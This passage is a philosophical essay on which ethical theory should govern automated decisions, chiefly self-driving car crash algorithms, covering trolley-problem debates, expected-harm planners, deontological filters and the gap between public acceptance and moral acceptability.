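# Which ethical theory should govern an automated decision, and can public acceptance justify the choice?

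## What an automated decision has to settle in advance

An automated decision is a choice affecting people that a system makes by a rule fixed or learned beforehand, without a human judging the individual case. A driverless car makes such a choice when it brakes or swerves, as does a program that ranks patients for a donor kidney or uses a risk score to detain a defendant without a judge weighing the case. Each choice disadvantages someone, and the rule that determines whom has moral content whether or not its designers thought of it that way. Because philosophers have long disagreed about what that content should be, a rival proposal is to measure which rules the public would accept and build those.

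A human driver who hits someone in the last half-second before a crash has usually followed no rule. Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* notes that such a driver tends to get the benefit of the doubt, whereas a car's code could fix the outcome before the crash begins. Driverless cars will never be perfectly safe, so they need some programmed response to crashes, as Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. Because makers choose this response in advance, they can expect questions about it that ordinary drivers don't face. At a Paris motor show in 2016, an interviewer asked Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes how the company's self-driving cars would respond in an accident, and he answered that they would always put the people inside first. After an outcry, von Hugo claimed that the press had taken him out of context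 and that Mercedes had not decided, as Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

The rule also covers a whole class of cases, so whoever writes it knows only the kinds of situation that the sensors can tell apart, not the people it will affect. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) doubted that this could work for the hardest choices. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Germany Drafts World’s First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars*, the commission held that a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, and so cannot "be clearly standardized". This is a fair warning against neat formulas, but a car in such a situation will still do something, and its code or training will determine what. If no one writes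 a rule for dilemmas, the car will handle them with whatever rule it already has for everything else.

The designer can't know in advance how any particular encounter will end, so has to work with probabilities. When a car nears a crossing where a pedestrian may or may not step out, it has to slow by some amount, and any amount trades the pedestrian's risk against other people's time. The trade hardly matters for one driver, but a fleet applies a setting chosen once to every crossing. If approaching slightly faster adds a one-in-a-million chance of a death each time, a hundred million approaches would add about a hundred deaths.

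### Three theories, and two ways to use them

Consequentialism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by total well-being. A designer who follows it needs to score the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities, then look for the rule with the best average score. Who bears the loss matters only if it changes the total.

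Deontology is the view that duties and rights make some acts forbidden or required whatever their total outcome. Philosophers call a duty a constraint when it rules out an option that would have the better outcome. A designer who believes in constraints therefore rules out some options before comparing the rest. Which options are ruled out then depends largely on how the designer describes them, for example as killing somebody or as failing to save somebody.

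Contractualism is the view that a rule is right if it could be justified to each person it affects, as a term of fair agreement. The designer considers how much each rule burdens each person compared with the alternatives. That burden gives the person a complaint against the rule, and the designer looks for a rule that leaves nobody with too strong a complaint. Unlike a utilitarian, a contractualist can refuse to let many small complaints outweigh one very large one.

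Picturing each ethical theory as a program causes a good deal of trouble. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) borrows a distinction from the literature on utilitarianism between a standard of rightness, which explains what makes acts right or wrong, and a decision procedure, which is a method for deliberating about what to do. Someone can hold that only utility makes acts right and still advise people to think in terms of gratitude and kindness, if thinking that way produces more utility than calculating does.

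Some philosophers have still written decision procedures for cars. Derek Leben's, as Keeling describes it, compares everyone's chance of survival under each available act and picks the act whose lowest chance is highest. Keeling thinks that algorithms of this kind fail for two practical reasons. A car may not know how many people a collision involves, let alone their chances of surviving it. And engineers mostly build such systems by training them on data, so the systems may contain no explicit rule for a philosopher to write. The second problem also applies to many systems other than cars. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on getting machines to act in accordance with human values. They found that the papers often used Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's distinction between top-down methods, in which the designer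 states principles, bottom-up methods, in which the system learns its behaviour from examples, and hybrids of the two.

Despite these problems, a theory can still serve as a standard for judging a car's behaviour. Engineers can train a car without any moral vocabulary, then check whether its behaviour over a million simulated crashes conforms to the theory. A consequentialist might prefer a car that brakes hard in its lane and never estimates a death toll, if this simpler car makes fewer mistakes and saves more people.

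### What acceptance is, and what it is not

People who discuss the proposal to go by public opinion tend to confuse four ideas. *Acceptance* means that a community approves of a rule or tolerates it, which surveys and observation can establish. *Moral acceptability* means that the rule deserves approval on moral grounds, which only argument can establish. The rule's *moral justification* is the set of reasons that show it to be right, or at least permissible. *Legitimacy* is an institution's right to impose a rule. An institution can have that right even when the rule is mistaken, as when a parliament sets a foolish speed limit.

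Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes acceptance from acceptability for risky technologies in general, and reports a case, first studied by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, that shows why the distinction matters. Planners of a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana asked local communities to nominate sites for a chemical facility, and the communities apparently did so. Nobody had told them that the plant would enrich uranium and carry radiological risks, and the company gave them no quantitative assessment of those risks. On this account, the company had also consulted communities farther away and passed over the ones closest to the proposed sites.

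So some people did accept the plan, in a sense, but this did little to show that it was morally acceptable, since the communities had agreed to something different and vaguer. The other two ideas are also distinct here. If the plant would in fact have been safe and its benefits fairly spread, there may have been a good justification for the site all along, and the nominations would have been no part of it. And if a licensing authority with proper powers had heard everybody, with all the facts available, and then misjudged the danger, it would have made the wrong decision despite having the right to decide.

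Deception, as in the Louisiana case, seems to be only one cause of the gap between public acceptance and moral acceptability. Better information closes only some of that gap, so acceptance by well-informed people may still not establish acceptability. van de Poel (2016), in *A Coherentist View on the Relation Between Social Acceptance and Moral Acceptability*, warns against equating the two. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, an exploratory study of only three projects that turned waste water back into drinking water, gives his warning some support. It concluded that even an ideal scheme of public participation would not be enough to ensure that a project was ethically acceptable.

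### A crash with three ways out

A single hypothetical crash is enough to show that the theories disagree. A car carrying one passenger is approaching two pedestrians, A and B, who are in its lane and too close to guarantee that it can stop in time. A bystander, C, stands on the pavement. The car can brake in its lane (BRAKE), swerve onto the pavement (PAVEMENT) or steer into a wall (WALL). Each figure is one person's risk of death under one option.

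| Option | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Passenger | Bystander C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| PAVEMENT | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| WALL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |

The numbers are stipulated rather than drawn from crash data. They give each person's chance separately and do not specify whether A and B would live or die together. Age, fault and right of way are not included.

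Every option puts someone in grave danger: the pedestrians if the car brakes, C if it mounts the pavement, and the passenger if it hits the wall. C is in no danger unless the car drives to where C is standing. Of the four people, only the passenger is riding in the car that causes the danger. The three theories disagree, among other things, about whether either fact should matter.

### The trolley problem and real driving

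The crash is a later version of a well-known case. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. She compared the driver to a surgeon who can save five patients by killing a sixth and using his organs. Both choices trade one life for five, but most people think that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon must not kill the patient. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a bystander who can divert the trolley with a switch, and a man on a footbridge who can stop it by pushing his large companion into its path. Nyholm explains that philosophers who work on these cases generally use "the trolley problem" to mean the question of why some people, by some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one when others may not.

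Foot's own answer distinguished the duty not to kill from the duty to aid. The driver must choose between killing one person and killing five, so two duties not to kill conflict, and the duty not to kill five is stronger. The surgeon must choose between killing one and failing to aid five, and Foot thought the duty not to kill was stronger than the duty to aid. Whether or not her answer is right, the comparison illustrates a method, which is to keep the numbers fixed, change one other feature, and see whether the verdict changes.

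Around 2015, newspapers began to present driverless cars as a real-life trolley problem, and researchers put crash dilemmas to millions of people in an online survey, the Moral Machine. Basl and Behrends say in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that such scenarios came to dominate public and academic discussion of the ethics of these cars. In a 2016 article, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids were among the first to ask whether the trolley problem was a good comparison.

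A common objection to the crash case is that it will not happen. According to Keeling, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have the control needed to choose. Davnall (2019) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing from vehicle dynamics that a real car always does best by making its best emergency stop. In the crash case, this would mean that the table's figures for PAVEMENT and WALL would never be good enough in real driving to compete with BRAKE. That may well be true, but it does not settle what the car should do if they were.

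Even if trolley cases are very rare, there could be many of them each year because people drive so much. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* starts from an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year. If a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year, though that rate is assumed for illustration, not measured. But nothing in Nyholm's account of two fatal crashes suggests a choice between victims. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and its occupant died. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona.

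Keeling thinks idealised cases are useful however often they occur, because they can show how one feature of an act bears on whether the act is permissible. He compares them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. No real gas is ideal, but physicists can still use the law to work out how pressure, volume and temperature vary together in many real gases. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd near a car. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist hits the crowd and the pedestrians die. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist dies. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling supposes that braking is permissible, and infers that something besides harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

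A case that may never occur can be useful in this way, though the analogy with gases slightly overstates its usefulness. Physicists can measure how far a given gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a comparable way to measure moral cases, and a committed consequentialist can accept the odd verdict about the motorcyclist and reject the intuition against it.

Nyholm and Smids also object that the outcomes in trolley cases are known, while programmers deal in risk, and that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of choice under risk. The designer lists the ways the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian waits), then assigns a degree of belief, cr(ωᵢ), to each world ωᵢ and a value, u(xᵢ), to the outcome xᵢ that an act would have in that world. The best-known rule is to choose the act with the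 largest sum Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ). Keeling says trolley cases help to settle u. The designer can use them to work out what makes an outcome bad, which can include the fact that the car killed someone and did not merely let someone die, and needs to know this before considering any probabilities.

This works if the badness of a risk is the badness of the harm multiplied by its probability. On that assumption, a 0.70 chance of killing C is seven-tenths as bad as killing C for certain. Many deontologists would object. They think of the duty not to kill as a prohibition, and a prohibition has to start applying at some level of risk, whether that is 0.70, 0.05 or one in a million. Foot's cases don't show what that level is, because every death in them is certain. On this point Nyholm and Smids seem to be right, since the designer of an automated rule has to choose a number and trolley cases don't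 provide one.

The critics' other main objection is that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Teachers who present the trolley problem usually tell students to ignore who might go to prison, but after a real crash that is among the first things people ask. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm have both argued that someone whose recklessness created a danger may be liable to bear more of it, whereas the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent. Keeling grants that trolley cases omit such considerations but denies that this matters, because if letting people die is morally relevant, it remains relevant when other considerations are present. That reply assumes that a consideration has the same force in different settings, which Lawlor (2022) gives reason to doubt in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in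 its path if doing so imposes risks on others, even if one ought to divert the trolley, because of how moral and legal responsibility are distributed on a road.

Himmelreich also objects that using trolley cases means looking for a moral answer when society needs a political one, a compromise that people who disagree about values could broadly accept. Keeling agrees that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance, but he denies that acceptance is enough, because a society might settle on an immoral rule, which there would be a moral reason to reject.

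Artificial cases have a narrower use than the headlines suggested. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that using dilemmas to validate a machine's decision algorithm misapplies philosophical thought experiments. That seems right, since passing a set of trolley cases is no evidence that a car drives well. Invented cases are for testing principles, and they work best when only one detail is changed. Suppose C's risk in the crash case falls from 0.70 to 0.10 and every other figure stays the same. Anyone who still refuses PAVEMENT has some objection besides the number of likely deaths, and anyone who refused it at 0.70 but allows it at 0.10 needs to explain at what risk between the two their answer changed.

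## Rules that minimise expected harm

A consequentialist can settle the crash case by adding. For each option, the designer multiplies each person's chance of suffering a harm by a weight for how bad that harm is, sums the products over everyone affected, and picks the option with the smallest sum:

E(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · hᵢ

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability that option a harms person i, and hᵢ is the weight of the harm. If death is the only harm and every death has a weight of 1, E(a) is the expected number of deaths. BRAKE comes to 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 1.05, PAVEMENT to 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75, and WALL to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.90. PAVEMENT has the lowest total, so the car should mount the pavement, where it will probably kill C, who was in no danger until then.

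If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is always best, these probabilities would change but the rule would not. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, note that his claim fails when the obstacles are at different distances from the car.

The weights cause more trouble. Suppose the four people's chances of a serious but survivable injury add up to 0.85 under BRAKE, 0.80 under PAVEMENT (where the car hits a lamp post) and 0.35 under WALL. If a serious injury is half as bad as a death, WALL now has the lowest sum, as it does for any weight above a third. If the designer instead counts the years of life each person stands to lose, the answer depends on who the four people are.

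| What the sum counts | BRAKE | PAVEMENT | WALL | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 | PAVEMENT |
| Deaths, plus serious injuries at half a death each | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.08 | WALL |
| Years of life, if the passenger has 10 left and the others 40 | 40.5 | 28.5 | 12 | WALL |
| Years of life, if A and B have 20 left, the passenger 40 and C 70 | 22 | 51 | 34 | BRAKE |

The chances of death are the same in every row, but each option is best under some way of counting harm. Nobody could therefore program "minimise expected harm" without first choosing how to count it.

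A calculation that counted only harms would also keep the car parked. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that driving always involves some risk, and that a machine that must avoid all risk will not move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A utilitarian therefore has to count the value of the journey as well as the harms.

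### Why the rule suits software

Much path-planning software already works roughly this way. It generates many possible paths, scores each with a cost function and follows the one with the lowest score. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) report that utilitarianism appeals to engineers because machines are good at maximising functions. They add that a cost function can handle probabilities and gives an answer in almost any traffic situation, whereas fixed rules must cover every unusual case and can conflict. But they think that estimating everybody's benefits and burdens is technically very hard, and that outsiders may struggle to predict what a car programmed this way will do.

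These are decent reasons to use expected harm as a decision procedure, in the sense Keeling borrowed from the literature on utilitarianism. They are poor evidence that it is the right moral standard, because an optimiser will minimise any function it is given. A car that minimises only its own passenger's risk is just as easy to build, and Li and Okhrin (2025) trained one for comparison in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. A deontologist can use the same software by deleting the forbidden paths before it compares the rest. At most, the fit between expected harm and the software counts against theories that nobody can state precisely enough to program, and even then the problem may be with the programming rather than the theory.

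Another risk is that the definition of harm will depend on what the software can measure. The calculation includes speed and mass because they are easy to measure, but it probably leaves out a pedestrian's fear of a car that passes too close.

### Acts, rules and the people who respond to them

Act consequentialists judge each choice by its own outcome. Rule consequentialists judge a rule by what would happen if people generally adopted it, and a choice by whether the best rule allows it. In Foot's surgeon case, killing one patient for his organs might have the best outcome on a single occasion, if nobody ever found out. But patients would avoid a hospital known to do this, so a rule allowing it would have bad outcomes.

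Critics of rule consequentialism argue that any rule can be improved by adding an exception for the occasions when breaking it does more good. With enough exceptions, the rule recommends exactly what act consequentialism recommends. Defenders usually answer that people can't learn a rule with so many exceptions, and will abuse the ones they do learn.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built this point about human limits into his moral theory. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, from a critical level, at which they work out which principles to have and what to do when these conflict. He thought critical thinking should be utilitarian. He imagined an archangel, with complete knowledge and no bias, who could think critically all the time, and contrasted it with a person who could only follow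 intuitions. Real people are somewhere between the two. They are short of time and information and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do more good by keeping to their principles than by calculating.

In Hare's account, the designer of an automated decision does the critical thinking, with months to do it and without the pressure of an imminent crash, and the finished program serves as the intuitive principles. Two of the reasons for simple rules are weaker here, because the program can be much more complicated than anything a child could learn and is not tempted to bend the rule in its own favour. But the car lacks the full knowledge of Hare's archangel. Geisslinger and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that it has no information about how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit, or whether the vehicle has airbags.

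People also respond to the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, discuss pedestrians who might run in front of automated cars because they know that the cars will stop. Suppose that a more cautious setting halves the chance of a death each time somebody steps out, but three times as many people step out. Deaths then rise by half, even though the setting is better in every encounter. Buyers may respond too. If a setting that sometimes chooses WALL deters people from buying cars that are safer than human drivers, a consequentialist has a reason to protect passengers more than the crash table suggests. An act consequentialist can also count these effects, by treating the programming of the fleet as one large act. The two views therefore differ less for a designer than for a driver, and the sum needs to cover the whole fleet and everyone who reacts to it.

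### Adding one person's loss to another's gain

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who has a painful operation to live longer gets the benefit herself. C gets nothing from the survival of A and B, yet in the utilitarian sum their survival outweighs C's death.

Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) describe a variation on the trolley case in which a car must hit either one person or five, and everyone it hits will die. The harms add up to 1 and 5, so a car that minimises total expected harm hits the one. If the five would only be injured, each with a harm of 0.2, the totals are equal. Their example stops at five people, but with a sixth the group's total would be 1.2, and the car would kill one person to spare six people an injury.

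If a consequentialist thinks 0.2 is too high a weight for that injury and uses 0.01 instead, the same thing still happens once there are 101 people in the group. Giving death absolute priority over injury would prevent it, but would also mean accepting any number of broken legs to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death, and nobody drives that way.

A better reply is that A and B are separate persons too. Each faces a risk of 0.50 under BRAKE, which is less than C's 0.70 under PAVEMENT. If the designer refuses to add A's and B's risks together, B's presence in the road makes no difference to the decision, and B might reasonably complain about that. This reply shows that the number of people at risk should matter, but not that it should matter in strict proportion, as the formula assumes.

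Consequentialists can also judge a rule before anyone knows who will be in the crash. At that point, lower total harm means a lower risk for the average person, an idea from which the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism. The German ethics commission accepted a similar argument. As Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) describe its report, the commission considered it inadmissible to sacrifice innocent people to save others, but found that minimising the number of victims does not violate human dignity if it rests on a forecast of probabilities and the victims' identities are still open. The argument works best when people face the various risks about equally often. A street vendor who stands on the pavement all day will be in C's place far more often than in A's, so a rule that lowers the average risk may well raise the vendor's.

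### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects automated vehicles to crash occasionally, so designers may have to rank one collision against another. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) repeats the philosopher Patrick Lin's question of which motorcyclist a car should hit if it must hit one of two and only one wears a helmet. If a helmet cuts the rider's risk of death from 0.50 to 0.30, the expected-harm rule always selects the helmeted rider, because that rider took a precaution. Lin thinks this looks like a targeting algorithm. The same problem can arise without a death, as in Zócalo Public Square's version, where the helmeted rider would be badly hurt and the other rider hurt worse.

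Rule consequentialists can answer that a rule of hitting the helmeted rider would discourage people from wearing helmets. Even a small drop in helmet use could outweigh the lives the rule saves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a country has a million helmeted riders and 20 such dilemmas a year, and that hitting the helmeted rider each time, instead of choosing at random, saves two lives a year. If a helmet lowers a rider's yearly risk of death by one in a thousand, the rule does more harm than good once more than 2,000 of the million riders stop wearing one.

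But riders would have little reason to stop wearing helmets. A helmeted rider's yearly chance of dying as the car's chosen victim would be about six in a million, whereas the helmet reduces the yearly chance of dying by one in a thousand. The answer therefore depends on a few riders overreacting to the news, which they might. If they didn't, the rule would still have the car hit the helmeted rider, and most people who find this unfair are not objecting to its effect on helmet use.

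A designer could instead keep information about helmets out of the decision. The readers who answered Robohub's poll preferred random chance to an informed choice. With the figures above, choosing at random adds 0.10 expected deaths per dilemma, which a consequentialist can accept only if something else in the calculation offsets them. Counting unfairness as a harm would do that, but the justification would then come from a principle of fairness rather than from the calculation.

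### Age and health

The last two rows of the table count years of life, and a designer could also adjust each year for the health of the person living it. Health economists call the result a quality-adjusted life year. With this weighting, a car would tend to steer towards people who are old or chronically ill. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) reject the weighting because it systematically favours the young and healthy, and because the German guidelines rule out decisions based on age.

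A consequentialist can give every death a weight of 1, but justifying that choice is harder. If death is bad because of what the victim loses, someone with 70 years left to live loses more than someone with 10, and equal weights don't reflect this difference.

One defence is that cars lack the information. The 2021 paper treats the problem as obsolete for its own framework because present technology cannot even predict whether a crash will kill someone or seriously injure them. That may be enough for an engineer, but the defence would fail if cars could read ages from people's phones. A rule consequentialist can add that people would fear cars that valued them less than their neighbours, and that the necessary records would invite misuse. These harms should be counted, but relying on them makes equal treatment depend on how strongly people react, which many of its supporters would find too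 weak a basis. Other consequentialists accept some weighting by age.

### Planners that put a cost on risk

Geisslinger's group turned these ideas into software for driving. Their 2021 framework defines a road user's risk as R = p · H, the probability of a collision times the estimated harm, and the 2022 planner calculates it in four steps, which it repeats at every moment of the drive:

1. The software generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path.
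2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, only risk counts.
4. The car follows the cheapest path.

The harm estimate leaves out age, gender and quality of life. It relies on the change in speed that a collision forces on each party:

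Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the parties approach each other. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94% of that speed and the car 6%. The formula also bears on another of Lin's questions, whether a car should hit an SUV or a compact. The two parties' shares always add up to the whole, so hitting the heavier vehicle spares its occupants partly at the expense of the car's own passenger.

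Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert Δv and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury or worse. They say they do not want to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability, but their measure gives the two the same weight. With the injury figures assumed earlier, minimising it would mean choosing WALL, at 1.25, over PAVEMENT, at 1.55.

Expected harm is only one part of the planner's risk cost:

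J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk, so minimising it alone is the expected-harm rule. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. J_R makes a risk count less when it falls on someone responsible for creating it, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The weights w set how much each part counts. The 2021 paper combines principles because each fails by itself. A rule based on equality alone, for example, would select two certain deaths over a tiny risk of slight injury to only one of the two people.

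If we leave out responsibility and give death a harm of 1, J_B in the crash case is 0.263 for BRAKE, 0.188 for PAVEMENT and 0.225 for WALL. J_E is 0.325, 0.358 and 0.400, in the same order. J_M is 1 for all three, since someone might die whatever the car does. With equal weights, PAVEMENT is still the best option. BRAKE becomes better only if equality has more than 2.25 times the weight of average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights, which they think should come from a social consensus, so much of the moral disagreement remains in the choice of w.

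They tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while other people's risk was lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in the simulated accidents mostly fitted this pattern, except that road users outside the car, taken together, suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The paper attributes this mismatch to inaccuracies in its risk model and the small number of accidents.

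Li and Okhrin used the same harm formula, and the first three parts of the cost, to train a car by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The car earns rewards for progress and smooth driving but must keep its expected risk cost under a limit, so the method caps harm rather than strictly minimising it. In 75 recorded traffic scenarios not used in training, the average risk to others under the strictest limit was 0.071 for this ethical version. It was 0.099 for a selfish version, trained to count only the car's own risk, and 0.398 for a simpler system with no risk cost. Most of the improvement therefore came from counting risk at all. The gap between the ethical and selfish versions is small compared with the variation between scenarios, which was about 0.07 for each. The ethical version was also safer for the car itself under two of the three limits,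 but not under the loosest.

A more recent planner returns to something close to the plain sum. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2022 planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have good information about that driver, who has almost none about the car. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do. It can minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two. Apart from a constant factor and a discount for later risks, that average is the sum of everybody's expected harm from colliding with the car.

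In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising this collective cost instead of the car's own risk cost lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only other people did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could predict it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles did not react to the car in these simulations or in the 2022 tests, so neither set of results can show whether people would step out more often in front of a car they expect to stop.

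## Rules that forbid certain acts

A planner that adds up risks will put C in danger whenever other people gain enough from it. Deontologists want to block some of these trades before any adding starts, and the usual way to do this in a program is a filter. The program first removes every option that breaks a constraint, then chooses among the rest:

F = {a : a breaks no constraint}

a* = the option in F with the smallest E(a)

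As before, E(a) is expected harm. A deontologist can accept the utilitarian sum in the second step, but will deny that a good total can justify restoring an option that the first step removed.

Suppose the filter's only constraint is that the car must not redirect a danger onto somebody uninvolved in it. This removes PAVEMENT, because C would be safe if the car stayed on the road. WALL has fewer expected deaths than BRAKE, so the car steers into the wall, even though PAVEMENT has fewer still.

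Dargasz (2025) built a small system along these lines in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge with people on it, some of whom fall into the river. Dargasz treats the duty not to push anyone off the bridge as a constraint, which software can enforce by blocking the moves that would break it. The robot has to learn rescuing people as a separate task because it takes a series of moves. When the two duties conflict, the robot follows a priority order learned from the feedback of a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. Dargasz thinks a robot that learned to push one person in to rescue another would arguably be reasoning soundly. Foot's surgeon case suggests the opposite, so the designer still needs a moral argument about which duty comes first.

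A filter can also reject every option. In the crash case, a ban on exposing anyone to more than a 0.40 risk of death would rule out all three options, but the car would still follow some course. The designer therefore needs a fallback, like the one in Geisslinger's planner, which considers only risk when no path is valid.

### Kant's universal law as a test in logic

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on policies that they could will everyone to follow. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, who deny that a machine can learn what is right from people's preferences alone, turn this into a formal test. They write an agent's plan as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), meaning that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. The plan passes if

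◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe it. In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent acted on them.

A thief steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. He can't avoid this result by limiting his plan to this one watch, because the test uses the most general reasons he thinks justify the theft. Kim and colleagues give a similar example for vehicles, in which the agent may be the designer of an ambulance's software. If ambulances used their sirens on every trip to arrive sooner, other drivers might start to ignore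 sirens. Whether they would is an empirical question, so the result of the test depends partly on facts.

The test is good at catching rules that work only while few people follow them, which are a danger when a company copies one program into a whole fleet. But it also seems to reject some harmless rules. A rule to take a side street because it is quicker would fail, since the street would not be quicker if every car took it. The test also fails to rule out PAVEMENT, the option that most worries deontologists here. If the designer chooses PAVEMENT because it lowers the expected number of deaths, that reason would usually still hold if every car acted on it.

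Kim and colleagues add a second test, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. They then maximise expected utility among the plans that pass both tests. Their system therefore also filters plans before choosing one, and local customs can affect the choice. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it, but may be acceptable where other drivers make allowances.

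### Using a person merely as a means

Kant also held that people should never treat anyone merely as a means. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) links this ban to the equal worth of all people and warns that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could look like approval of the idea that some people are worth more than others.

On a narrow reading, a plan uses someone as a means only if it would not work without that person. A designer could check this by deleting the person from the car's model of the scene and running the plan again. The plan in Thomson's footbridge case fails this check, because the trolley would not stop without the large man's body. A plan to slow a car with failed brakes by hitting a cyclist would fail for the same reason. PAVEMENT passes, because it would save A and B just as well if C were not there.

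Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the ban more broadly in 2006, when it ruled on a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. According to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, the court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for other potential victims, because this would degrade them to mere instruments. But the plan to shoot down the plane doesn't need the passengers either, and would work better without them on board. The broad reading would rule out PAVEMENT, but it seems to rely less on the idea of using people than on a prior belief that nobody may sacrifice the innocent. The commission acknowledges that the court's position is controversial in law and ethics, but thinks lawmakers should respect it.

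### Doing harm and redirecting it

Many deontologists think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. An interviewee in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* thinks engineers could program this distinction. Such a machine might allow a person to come to harm, but it would never steer into a lane with one person to avoid hitting five.

The distinction is harder to apply to a moving car. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a trolley that is taking a passenger to hospital when the driver sees an innocent person trapped on the track. If the driver stops, the passenger will die of existing injuries. It seems clear that the driver must stop, and the best explanation seems to be that carrying on would be doing harm. By the same reasoning, a car that hits A and B in its own lane has harmed them, even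 if it was braking.

*The New Trolley Problem* points out that the agent in Foot's original case was the driver, not Thomson's better-known bystander. If the car is like that driver, it seems to have a duty not to kill C and a stronger duty not to kill A and B, which weakens the case against PAVEMENT.

A deontologist therefore needs a further reason to remove PAVEMENT, and the obvious one is that C was off the road. Kamm (2024) asks whether someone may turn a trolley off its track and down a slope towards a person far from any track. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, draw on Foot's and Thomson's early papers to separate involved from uninvolved people, and prefer this distinction to minimising harm alone. C was relying on the pavement, which exists so that people can keep out of the way of cars, whereas a workman on a side track has no similar assurance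 that he is out of the way of trolleys.

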